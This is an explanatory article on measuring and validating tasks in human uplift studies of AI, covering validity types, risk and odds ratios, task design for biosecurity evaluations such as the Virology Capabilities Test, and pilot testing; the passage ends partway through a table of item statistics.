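# Validating tasks and test items in studies of human performance with AI

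## What studies of people working with AI measure

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance by comparing them with people who lack it. Most tests of AI don't involve people. A researcher gives a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and counts the right answers. This measures what the model can do once someone has framed the question well, but not whether an ordinary person gets more done with the model than without it, since that person may ask the wrong thing or disbelieve a correct reply.

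Governments and AI companies want to know this because they have begun to tie decisions to test results. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, and several developers have published frameworks under which certain results call for stronger safeguards. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, argue that most of the methods behind these rules compare AI systems with each other and miss their effect on users, a gap that human uplift studies could fill. At least one company has already acted on such results. Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the stricter safety level it gave its model Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (The word "uplift"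 presumes a gain. Paskov and colleagues concede that it is a misnomer, since some of these studies find none.)

### From recruitment to headline number

Suppose a foundation that funds small charities wants to know whether a chatbot helps untrained volunteers check a charity's accounts. It recruits 200 adults with no bookkeeping experience, asks how often they use AI, and gives them a short arithmetic exercise to measure their initial skill. A computer then randomly assigns 100 of them to an AI group, which gets one particular chatbot plus internet search, and the other 100 to a control group, which gets only internet search with AI summaries switched off. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because people who choose to use chatbots probably differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't, and those differences would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

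Each volunteer receives the same folder of papers and has two hours to work on three tasks, or pieces of work: matching the ledger to the bank statements, checking the expense claims against the receipts, and checking the report on a grant. An accountant has planted four errors in each task. Each error is an item, the smallest part that graders score separately, and a volunteer earns one point for identifying it and giving the correct figure. The graders don't know which volunteers had the chatbot. A volunteer needs at least nine of the twelve points to pass.

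The tasks, instructions, time limit, scoring rules and graders together make up the instrument. If the foundation uses a stricter grader or allows a third hour, it has a different instrument, even though the accounts in the folder haven't changed.

Sixty people in the AI group pass, compared with 30 in the control group. The foundation announces that volunteers with AI were twice as likely to pass. It counted everyone it assigned, including the few in the AI group who never opened the chatbot, so the figure measures the effect of giving people access to it. The effect on those who used the chatbot is a separate quantity and is probably larger.

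The foundation cares about the ability to check accounts, not the twelve planted errors themselves. That ability is the construct, the thing the instrument is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which gave the idea its standard form, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." The link between ability and performance is assumed because nobody observes the ability itself; the graders observe only a page of notes, which they turn into a score from 0 to 12.

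Two separate things can be wrong with that number. It may be noisy: a volunteer slept badly, a grader was generous, the errors happened to be of a sort that one person notices easily. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = variance from real differences / (variance from real differences + variance from noise)

If the variance of the volunteers' scores is 10 and real differences account for 7 of it, reliability is 0.7. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If all twelve planted errors were addition mistakes, the test might rank volunteers very consistently by their arithmetic but show little about whether they would notice that someone had paid an invoice twice. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores.

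### Three ways to state one result

Write p₁ for the success rate in the AI group and p₀ for the rate in the control group. Researchers report the comparison in one of three forms, here with the foundation's numbers:

- difference in success rates = p₁ − p₀ = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀ = 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.0
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 3.5

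"Risk" comes from medicine and here means the chance of success. The odds are successes divided by failures, so 60 passes and 40 failures give odds of 1.5. A reader who sees an odds ratio of 3.5 in a summary will very likely take it to mean that people with AI were three and a half times as likely to pass, which the data don't support. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly.

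Confusing the odds ratio with the risk ratio does little harm when success is rare in both groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the main sequence of tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79 and the odds ratio works out at 0.78.

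Odds ratios and risk ratios differ more when effects are larger. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 that they label as an interval for the odds ratio. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. Treating 4.16 as a risk ratio would give an accuracy of about 21% with AI.

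The difficulty of the test also limits the risk ratio. Since no success rate exceeds 100%, the ratio can be at most 3.3 if the control group passes 30% of the time, and at most 1.7 if it passes 60% of the time. A foundation that planted easier errors would therefore have lowered the largest ratio its study could find. Because of this limit, a risk ratio is nearly uninterpretable without the two underlying rates, and a careful report gives all three.

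### Four kinds of validity

Researchers who run experiments on people usually classify threats to their conclusions using a scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., 2026) uses the scheme's four types of validity and gives AI examples for each.

Construct validity concerns whether a study's measures and conditions match the ideas they stand for. Kelly and colleagues describe a study that uses counts of words or grammatical mistakes to measure writing quality. A chatbot will improve both scores whether or not it improves the argument.

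Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that access to the AI caused the difference between groups. If control participants secretly use a chatbot on their phones, both groups get similar help, and the gap between them shrinks for a reason unrelated to how useful the AI is. A model update halfway through the study can also weaken internal validity.

External validity is the extent to which a study's results hold for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. If a tool helps beginners a great deal but doesn't help experts, a study of beginners is a poor guide to the tool's effect in a professional firm.

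Statistical conclusion validity asks whether the data are sufficient for the stated claim about the existence and size of an effect. With 30 people in each group, Kelly and colleagues calculate, a study has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. (That figure fits the strict significance threshold they recommend for new claims, p < 0.005. At the customary 0.05 the chance is about one in three, which is still bad.)

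The instrument affects construct validity most directly, because its tasks and scoring rules determine what the scores measure. It also affects statistical conclusion validity. Noisy scores make a real difference harder to detect, and a test that nearly everyone fails (a floor effect) or nearly everyone passes (a ceiling effect) leaves little room for a difference to appear. Internal validity suffers if graders know who had the AI or if the scoring rules change partway through, and artificial tasks weaken external validity. Even a good instrument cannot correct for a control group that cheated.

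Scoring errors can change a study's measured effect even when they occur at the same rate in both groups. Suppose the foundation's graders fail one in five of the volunteers who deserved to pass. Passes fall from 60 to 48 in one group and from 30 to 24 in the other. The risk ratio is still 2.0, but the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24 and the odds ratio from 3.5 to 2.9. Suppose instead that the graders pass one in ten of those who deserved to fail. The counts are then 64 and 37, and the risk ratio drops to 1.7.

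### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The theorists who developed the modern idea of validity rejected the common term "validated test". "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." One test can support several inferences, some sound and some not. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity applies to the meaning people attach to a score and to any action they base on it, both of which can vary with who took the test and in what setting.

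A test can support sound conclusions in one setting but not in another. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors still use it to follow patients after treatment, but they no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because the level is often high when there is no cancer and because finding a cancer early often doesn't help the patient.

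Messick describes two problems that can distort the meaning of a score. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as the all-addition version of the accounts test would. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, volunteers who read slowly would score too low if the foundation's instructions were full of legal jargon, and anyone who noticed that the file names revealed where the errors were would score too high. Messick admits that people often dispute which influences count as irrelevant. In studies with AI, this dispute arises as soon as a volunteer copies out an answer that the chatbot found. The point earned is good evidence of what a volunteer with a chatbot can deliver, but poor evidence of what the volunteer understands. The foundation has to decide which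 of the two it meant to measure before it can say whether the score is valid.

Cook and Hatala explain measurement theorist Michael Kane's scheme, which breaks the reasoning into four steps that can each fail separately. For the accounts study, the steps are as follows.

1. From answer to score. A volunteer writes that the March rent appears twice, and a grader awards a point. This step needs clear scoring rules and trained graders.
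2. From score to ability. Nine points out of twelve stands for how the volunteer would do across the whole range of errors that such accounts could contain. That requires enough items, sampled sensibly from the range, and scores that are reasonably consistent.
3. From ability on the test to performance in real life. An actual charity's accounts come with missing receipts, no two-hour limit, and no hint that there is anything to find. The best support would be evidence that people who score well also catch errors in real books.
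4. From real performance to a decision. The foundation gives every charity a chatbot and stops paying for an outside accountant.

Evidence for one step doesn't carry over to the next. A research team can show that scores are highly consistent without knowing whether they predict anything outside the study. Cook and Hatala therefore advise writing down the assumptions behind a planned conclusion in advance and testing the most doubtful ones first. In practice, researchers are tempted to test the easiest ones instead.

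Some dispute that the fourth step is part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. Separating them seems useful for uplift studies. The foundation could be right that the chatbot doubles the pass rate and still be wrong to dismiss the accountant, for example because the 40% of volunteers who fail even with AI would miss things that matter. More testing of the volunteers wouldn't settle whether to dismiss the accountant, because that depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

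### What practitioners report

Many of these studies are never published, or are published with little detail on method, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who run them. In July and August 2025 they spoke to 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached, about 16 separate studies. Nine of the studies were published, four were under review, and three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. All but one were randomized trials. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, so the foundation's sample of 200 volunteers is fairly large for the field. Only half the research teams included a social scientist.

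Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from the interviews: measurement, the choice of control condition, recruitment, differences in participants' skill with AI, keeping the AI system constant, AI use by the control group, participants' expectations, documentation under secrecy, and the interpretation of results after models have changed. On measurement, the interviewees worried most about realism and coverage. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, asked why anyone should care about the uplift if the tasks don't resemble real ones. Another pointed out that a study has to pick one route to a goal, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

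Paskov and colleagues rate measurement as a familiar problem that AI makes more frequent or more severe, and they consider the standard remedies still largely adequate. That seems fair for realism and coverage, which troubled test designers long before chatbots, but it is less convincing for scoring work that an AI partly wrote. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI tools can change the nature of the task. Paskov and colleagues sort the challenges by construct, internal and external validity. They leave out statistical conclusion validity because the practitioners they interviewed didn't complain about statistical estimation, yet much of the harm from unreliable scores is to statistical conclusions. They interviewed only 16 people, mostly American and only one from an AI company, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that practitioners don't have this problem.

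Kelly and colleagues set out what a good study should do. To the four types of validity they add a fifth principle, on transparency and on whether others can repeat and verify the work. From these five they derive 33 guidelines, each with practical steps, a rationale, and the phase of research it applies to. Under guideline 27, which covers the instrument, researchers should have people think aloud as they read the instructions, pilot the full procedure on a separate sample, check the agreement between graders and the consistency of scores, look for floor and ceiling effects, and report everything they changed as a result. The paper's reason is that standardized instruments for measuring AI's effect on human performance largely don't exist, so each team has to build and validate its own.

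They also offer a template for a properly limited claim. For the foundation, it would read roughly: "Among adults without bookkeeping experience, assignment to chatbot access raised the share who passed a two-hour check of sample accounts by an estimated 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 43), compared with internet search alone. Claims about other people, other accounts or other chatbots need further evidence." This is less striking than "twice as likely", but it gives readers most of the information they need to challenge the claim.

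Kelly and colleagues propose the framework for designing and reviewing studies, and eventually for setting standards. They say that nobody has yet piloted it or checked whether studies that follow it turn out better, and that the research community has not systematically reviewed it. They want expert review and pilot tests before anyone relies on it for any of these purposes. Most of its parts are old and well tried in medicine, psychology and economics, but their combination and the adaptations to AI are untested.

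## How tasks are chosen and written

In the accounts example, an accountant planted twelve errors in a folder. A real research team has to justify such choices, because a different twelve could have produced a different result. The team usually starts from a broad question, "does this model help a novice do X?", where X is too big to test whole. It then has to reduce X to a task that a participant can attempt in a fixed time and a grader can score, and record what it left out.

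### From a question to a set of items

Suppose X is "find out whether money has gone missing from a small charity". The designers begin by describing the real activity, so they talk to accountants who do it and preferably watch them work. They may learn things they couldn't have guessed from the foundation's tidy folder, such as that much of the job is getting hold of the papers, or that accountants grow suspicious of a treasurer who never takes a holiday.

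It also helps to write down early how the AI might make a difference. Kelly and colleagues, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, want researchers to trace the path from a feature of the AI, through what the user does with it, to an intermediate result and then the outcome, and to list in advance the ways it might fail. For the accounts, the path might start with the chatbot's ability to read photographed pages. The volunteer would upload the ledger and ask for mismatches, the chatbot would list doubtful entries, and the volunteer would check them against the bank statements. If the study's laptops can't upload photographs, the volunteer can't use that feature, and the designers would want to know that before blaming the chatbot for a poor result.

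Next they split the activity into routes, which are different ways of reaching the goal, and steps, which are the stages of each route. A volunteer could find missing money by matching the ledger to the bank statements, by comparing this year's spending with last year's, or by phoning suppliers to check that they exist. The steps of the matching route are to put both records in date order, pair the entries, and explain any that remain unpaired.

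Then the designers choose which routes and steps to test. Good reasons to pick a step are that it matters to the decision, that novices tend to get stuck there, and that the AI could plausibly help. In practice, designers also give a lot of weight to how easy a step is to score. They tend to leave out phone calls, for example, because phone calls don't produce a clear right answer within two hours, as matching records does.

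Writers draft the items only at this stage. Each item needs materials, an instruction, an answer key and a rule for awarding the point. Experts who did not write the item then attempt it without seeing the key. They report whether their answer matches the key, whether another answer is equally defensible, and whether a real charity's books could look like the ones in the item.

Hong and colleagues made similar cuts for their eight-week laboratory trial. They reduced a long biological procedure to five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence, and left out obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory. They simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine them all into one continuous project. They therefore warn against drawing conclusions about whether a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

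### What the untested routes can hide

Suppose the foundation tests only the matching of ledger and bank statements, and suppose that the true chances of a volunteer finding the missing money are these:

| Route | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Match ledger to bank statements | 30% | 30% |
| Compare this year with last year | 10% | 40% |
| Phone the suppliers | 20% | 20% |
| At least one of the three | 49.6% | 66.4% |

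The last row assumes that a volunteer tries all three routes and that success on each is independent of success on the others. The chance of finding the money is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.496 without the chatbot and 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.664 with it. Even a perfectly run study of matching would find no uplift, although the chatbot raises the overall chance of success by about 17 percentage points. A study of the year-by-year comparison would show a fourfold increase in success with the same chatbot.

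Steps within a route combine differently. All of them have to succeed, so their chances of success multiply, and a gain at one step can be lost at the next. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of the AI group completed the task of keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the control group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap made no visible difference to how many people finished the core sequence, because nearly everyone in both groups failed at least one of the other two tasks in it.

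The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about realism and about testing only a single route, but they thought they had to narrow tasks to study anything at all. Seven of the sixteen studies they discussed concerned worst-case misuse, where the difficulty is greatest because an attacker has many options and researchers often lack a precise account of what the attacker is trying to do. Designers can test a few routes in detail or many superficially. Making the setting more natural also makes it easier for participants to share help across groups.

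Paskov and colleagues conclude that incomplete coverage is defensible if a team specifies its constraints clearly, reports them openly and matches them to its research question. That standard is reasonable for a paper, but it does less to protect people who read only the summary from misunderstanding the result. Paskov and colleagues expect policymakers to treat a finding about one route as a finding about the whole risk. Listing the untested routes next to the headline number would probably help more than a paragraph in the limitations.

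Another response is to build many narrow tests. SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics, takes this approach. Bryce Cai, who works on its biology evaluations, explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each test measures one specific capability, and SecureBio then assembles a suite of tests to cover one kind of attack. If a different threat becomes more pressing, it can reuse the tests in a new suite. This covers the steps better, but it doesn't test how people connect the steps or choose a route in the first place. A study that assigns the route can't detect whether the chatbot helps people choose one. For example, a novice may never think of comparing this year with last year, and suggesting that comparison may be the most useful thing the chatbot does.

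### Building tasks, borrowing them, or using people's own work

Tasks built specifically for a study fit its research question most closely. Hong and colleagues wanted to know how novices cope without a teacher, so they gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. No existing question set would have let the team observe this. But a team that builds new tasks has no earlier results to compare with and only a rough idea of how hard the tasks are.

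Zhang and colleagues instead gave novices about 210 questions and tasks from eight existing benchmarks, far more than one team could write from scratch. They also had scores from human experts for four of the benchmarks. The drawback is that these benchmarks were written to test models. An expert who writes a question in the correct technical terms and includes the relevant details has already noticed that something is wrong and described it properly, which may be the part a novice can't do. Hong and colleagues criticize the habit of treating scores on such questions as predictions about novices.

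Borrowed comparison scores also depend on the conditions under which they were collected. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the question sets, so extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage over the experts.

Small changes to a borrowed task can alter what it measures. One of the eight benchmarks was a long virology design exercise in which models working alone had to find the relevant literature. Zhang and colleagues gave the human participants the key published paper. They acknowledge that this made the task closer to a reading exercise than a search, and they suspect it explains why this was the only benchmark on which AI access made no difference.

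The third source is the participants' own work, as in the trials with software developers. Participants list jobs they would be doing anyway, and a computer selects the jobs on which they may use AI. The tasks are therefore realistic, and participants know the background and care about the result. However, each participant's jobs are different, so there is no common answer key, and researchers usually use time taken or ratings instead. Participants may also leave out jobs that they think AI would spoil. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce a tool to some staff before others because of limited capacity, and that researchers could use these rollouts to compare people doing ordinary work. Such comparisons can only cover work that the company already does.

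Researchers can't draw tasks from participants' own work when the participants are novices who have no work in the field yet, and they can't ask attackers to list the tasks they do. Studies of misuse therefore have to either write new tasks or borrow existing ones, and the value of borrowed tasks depends on how carefully they were made.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The designers of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from which Zhang and colleagues took 60 questions, have described how they chose and wrote its questions. Each of the 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the designers wanted to measure troubleshooting because the knowledge it requires passes between colleagues in conversation and rarely appears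 in textbooks.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six years), by email and by talking to dozens of them at a large virology conference. The recruits wrote questions based on problems in their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the questions they could answer. Of more than 500 submitted questions, 322 remained.

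(SecureBio counts 68 contributing experts. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57. The two may be counting different groups.)

To get a human reference score, SecureBio asked virologists to answer questions in their declared specialties. They could use any resource except AI and colleagues. On average they got 22.1% right, which looks very low for a test that experts wrote and checked.

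The format is part of the explanation. In the version the experts took, each question has four to ten statements, and a participant has to identify every correct one to score. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would have a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of getting a seven-statement question fully right. An average of 22.1% is therefore compatible with experts who know their field quite well.

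The experts' low scores are also compatible with some answer keys being wrong. Each key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio takes the low scores to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at finding their peers' consensus, while AI models are surprisingly good at it. But SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and admits that expert knowledge is becoming an unreliable standard for judging answers. Expert review is more likely to catch an idiosyncratic answer than a mistake that the whole specialty shares.

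Comparing a model's score with the expert score needs care, because a model normally takes the whole test and each expert took only a tailored part. SecureBio therefore also compared them on the same questions. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had in common. On a sister test about work with human pathogens, the expert score no longer separates good models from better ones. Every model that Reflection AI had evaluated by November 2026 scored above it, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

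The check against web search creates a different problem when researchers give the questions to people. In most human uplift studies, the control group has internet search, so removing every question that novices can look up removes the questions on which that group would have done well. The check makes sense for testing a model, since researchers learn little from a question that a search engine can answer.

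Imagine 100 draft questions. Novices with internet search find the answers to 40 and guess another 3. Novices with a chatbot answer the same 40 plus 20 more. That is 60% against 43%, a risk ratio of 1.4. Now delete the 40 searchable questions. The chatbot group answers 20 of the remaining 60 and the search group 3, which is 33% against 5%, a ratio of 6.7. Neither the people nor the chatbot have changed. Uplift on such items means uplift on problems that search can't solve. That may well be the interesting kind, but a reader who takes it for uplift on virology problems in general will get a badly inflated figure. (In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the internet-only novices scored about 5% on the VCT questions.)

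### Tasks that have no best answer

An item can pass expert review and still leave participants unsure what the researchers want. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers may call a participant's decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the same information.

Their definition of a decision task has five parts. There is an uncertain state of the world θ, a signal v that carries information about it, a joint probability π(v, θ) for each combination of signal and state, a set of possible actions a, and a scoring rule S(a, θ). A rational person uses the signal to work out how probable each state is,

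q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), summing over all states θ′

and then picks the action with the highest expected score:

best action = the a that maximizes Σ q(θ) S(a, θ), summing over all states θ

Their running example is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed, with an AI prediction to help them. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking earns −0.5 if it would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been late. If q is the probability of a delay, the expected scores are:

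- booking: 0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q
- not booking: −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q = −0.5 + 1.3q

The two are equal when q = 1/2.8, or about 0.36, so the best answer is to book whenever the chance of delay is below 36%. If the researchers don't tell participants the payoffs, someone who books despite a 40% chance of delay has behaved sensibly by ordinary standards. The researchers would score this as a mistake and might attribute it to misplaced trust in the AI, when the participant was solving a different problem from theirs. It would be just as wrong to mark someone down for booking at a 10% risk because that flight turned out to be late.

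Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one condition. Another 25 did not, and 4 reported too little to tell. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyze their answers.

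The argument is about claims that people decide badly. A study that only compares two groups' scores doesn't need a rational ideal, but vague instructions can still distort the comparison. The foundation awards a point for each planted error and deducts nothing for false alarms. If it doesn't tell the volunteers this, a cautious one may report only the three entries in a task that are certainly wrong, while another reports thirty and catches all four planted errors. Chatbots readily produce long lists, so the AI group could score higher by reporting more entries rather than by checking better. Adding a sentence to the instructions to explain the scoring would remove most of the problem.

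In one part of the virology design exercise, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a section of the prompt out of the participants' version. Three of the ten grading criteria for that part concerned the missing section, so even a perfect answer to the prompt participants saw could meet only seven. The researchers noticed and scored participants on those seven, but they still scored the models on all ten, so the two sets of scores for that part are not strictly comparable.

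Real work is underspecified, and figuring out what matters is much of what novices find hard, but a task can leave the method open and still make the goal clear. Hong and colleagues withheld instructions on purpose, which is a fair test for people with internet access because they can look up a method. A task should still state what will be scored, because participants can't look up a rule that exists only in the researchers' files.

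Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant before recruiting real ones, to see how much the information under study would improve that participant's score. If even the ideal participant gains very little from the AI's predictions, the task can't show whether real people use them well.

### Harmless stand-ins

When an activity is too dangerous to test directly, researchers replace it with harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills. In cybersecurity, they set up laboratory environments for the participants who play the attackers. Hong and colleagues used only low-risk biological materials and, as a further precaution, kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that the product of one had nothing to do with the next. SecureBio left a small amount of material out of the VCT because it considered the material too hazardous. The rest of the test covers standard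 methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work.

A stand-in is useful only if success on it correlates with success on the real task, and this can fail in several ways. The harmless version may tolerate more mistakes. Separate tasks don't test whether someone can carry a result from one stage to the next. A model that refuses a dangerous request will often help with a similar harmless one. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this last problem by using models without the usual safety classifiers, the filters that block risky exchanges. In the virology design exercise, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. A study with stand-ins is therefore better evidence about what a model could contribute than about what a member of the public would gain from using it.

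Nobody can directly check the link between a stand-in task and the dangerous one, since that would mean running the dangerous version, so studies have to rely on expert judgment. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that, before a study starts, researchers survey domain experts and decision-makers about how good the stand-in is and register what people expect the results to imply for the real world. The timing seems important because people who dislike the results could otherwise decide afterwards that the stand-in was poor.

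### Secret items, published items and shared libraries

Another advantage of stand-ins is that researchers can publish them. Hong and colleagues printed their task descriptions and success criteria in full after an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorized publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on that board. Publication lets outsiders challenge the tasks as too easy or the criteria as too strict.

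When test items are secret, outsiders have to trust the team because they can't check whether a question is ambiguous, whether its key is wrong or whether the set leans towards topics that models happen to know. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to share all study materials, including instructions, scoring rubrics and AI prompts. Many of the studies that matter most to governments fall far short of this. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies often don't disclose in their published model reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. Disclosing these details would pose no obvious danger.

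Participants can find published test items online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full. The team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. For the other, which had fewer questions online, it asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. For the private benchmarks, it had used code names and made participants promise not to share the questions.

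Items can also leak into a model's training data. Developers try to filter out test questions, a step called decontamination, but they can only remove questions they recognize. Reflection AI lists this step for both its early and its later training data. The gap between the groups shrinks if control participants look up the answers and grows if the model has memorized them, but that growth isn't evidence of how the model would help with a new problem.

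Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, a middle option between full secrecy and full publication in which the amount of detail disclosed depends on the audience. For an instrument like the VCT, the public could see the format, the time limits, the review process, the share of drafts rejected and a few retired questions, while an outside panel could read everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish its opinion. Readers would still have to trust the panel, but they would not have to rely only on the people who ran the study.

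Several interviewees wanted to go further and have a consortium of organizations contribute to shared libraries of tasks. The economic case is strong, since SecureBio needed dozens of specialists and discarded over a third of what they wrote. Shared tasks would also make results easier to compare and let evidence build up about which items work.

The drawbacks of a shared library are less obvious. The more teams use an item, the sooner it leaks. If the library leaves out a route, every study that relies on it leaves out the same route, and agreement among those studies may be mistaken for independent confirmation. Keeping sensitive items in one place also makes the collection an attractive target for theft. Finally, items have to be replaced as they leak or become too easy, and no single organization has much reason to pay for this. Paskov and colleagues suggest that governments and philanthropic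 funders do so.

Much of what a library could hold doesn't need to be secret, though. Maps of routes and steps, wording for instructions, scoring templates and review procedures remain useful after publication, and new teams currently have to reinvent them. Sharing these openly and keeping the actual items in a smaller, regularly replaced private pool would provide much of the savings. Results would be somewhat less comparable across studies, because different items written from the same template may still differ in difficulty.

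## Piloting tasks and setting their difficulty

Reviewers can judge whether an item is correct and realistic by reading it, but they can't reliably tell how many novices will get it right. To find out, a team runs a pilot, a small rehearsal of the study with people like those it plans to recruit. The foundation might try its folder of accounts on 40 volunteers before it pays for the 200 whose results will count. It would learn whether volunteers understand the instructions, whether two hours is long enough, whether the planted errors are much too easy or too hard, whether people in the control group cheat, and whether one item gives away the answer to another.

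### How four pilots reshaped one study

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes its pilots in unusual detail. The study tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. Participants did coding tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used, and half of them had a chatbot. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The first problem was cheating. In a pilot with 39 people from a crowd-work platform, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The team gave the next 107 people stricter warnings, and the rate fell to about 25%. If a quarter of the control group works like the AI group, the measured difference shrinks by about a quarter, and the sample needed to detect it grows by nearly 80%. The platform didn't allow screen recording, so the team moved to one that did. Recordings from the next two pilots, with 20 people each,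 showed no cheating.

The recordings showed participants scrolling back and forth through the quiz because the code printed in one question helped them answer another. Psychometricians call this local item dependence. It rewards people for searching the quiz rather than for knowing the library, and it counts one piece of knowledge twice. Shen and Tamkin split the quiz into pages so that no question contained hints for another on the same page.

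They also cut the coding tasks from five to two. With five, people in the AI group finished more tasks in the time allowed and so met more of the library's concepts before the quiz. This would have mixed up any harm from relying on the AI with the benefit of having seen more material.

In the last pilot, only 60% of the control group finished both remaining tasks within 35 minutes, compared with 90% of the AI group. Recordings showed that control participants were losing time on ordinary Python syntax, which had nothing to do with Trio, so the team added syntax hints to the instructions. In the main study, 22 of 26 control participants finished, and the AI group's speed advantage, which had been statistically significant in the pilot, no longer was (p = 0.39). Chance may partly explain the change, since the samples were small. But it's quite possible that the AI had mostly been saving people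 the trouble of looking up syntax, and that without the hints the study would have reported a productivity gain.

The quiz went through five versions. Shen and Tamkin checked that each question had a suitable average score and that people who did well on it also tended to do well overall. They left out code-writing questions, where someone who understood a concept could lose points for a misplaced bracket. The final quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total, and the team registered the scoring rubric before the main study.

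Pilots are much worse at predicting how large an effect will be. Researchers often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the last pilot, the AI group did worse on the quiz by d = 1.7, a very large effect. Shen and Tamkin halved this to 0.85 when they planned the main study, because small pilots tend to exaggerate effects. The main study, with 52 people, found an effect of 0.74. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work. If Shen and Tamkin had used the pilot's figure in a standard sample size calculation, they would have planned for only seven people per group. A study of that size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.74.

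In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly and colleagues more cautiously recommend planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own. Detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 130 people per group at the usual significance threshold, five times as many as Shen and Tamkin had.

### Difficulty and discrimination

A pilot also produces statistics for each item. The simplest is difficulty, which confusingly goes up as items get easier:

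difficulty = number of people who got the item right / number who attempted it

Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger from weaker participants. One simple version ranks people by their total score, splits them into halves, and compares the halves:

discrimination = share right in the stronger half − share right in the weaker half

Suppose that the foundation's 40 pilot volunteers work without a chatbot and that four of the twelve planted errors give these results:

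| Planted error | Right, stronger 20 | Right, weaker 20 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March rent paid twice | 14 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Addition mistake | 20 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Grant money spent after the grant ended | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
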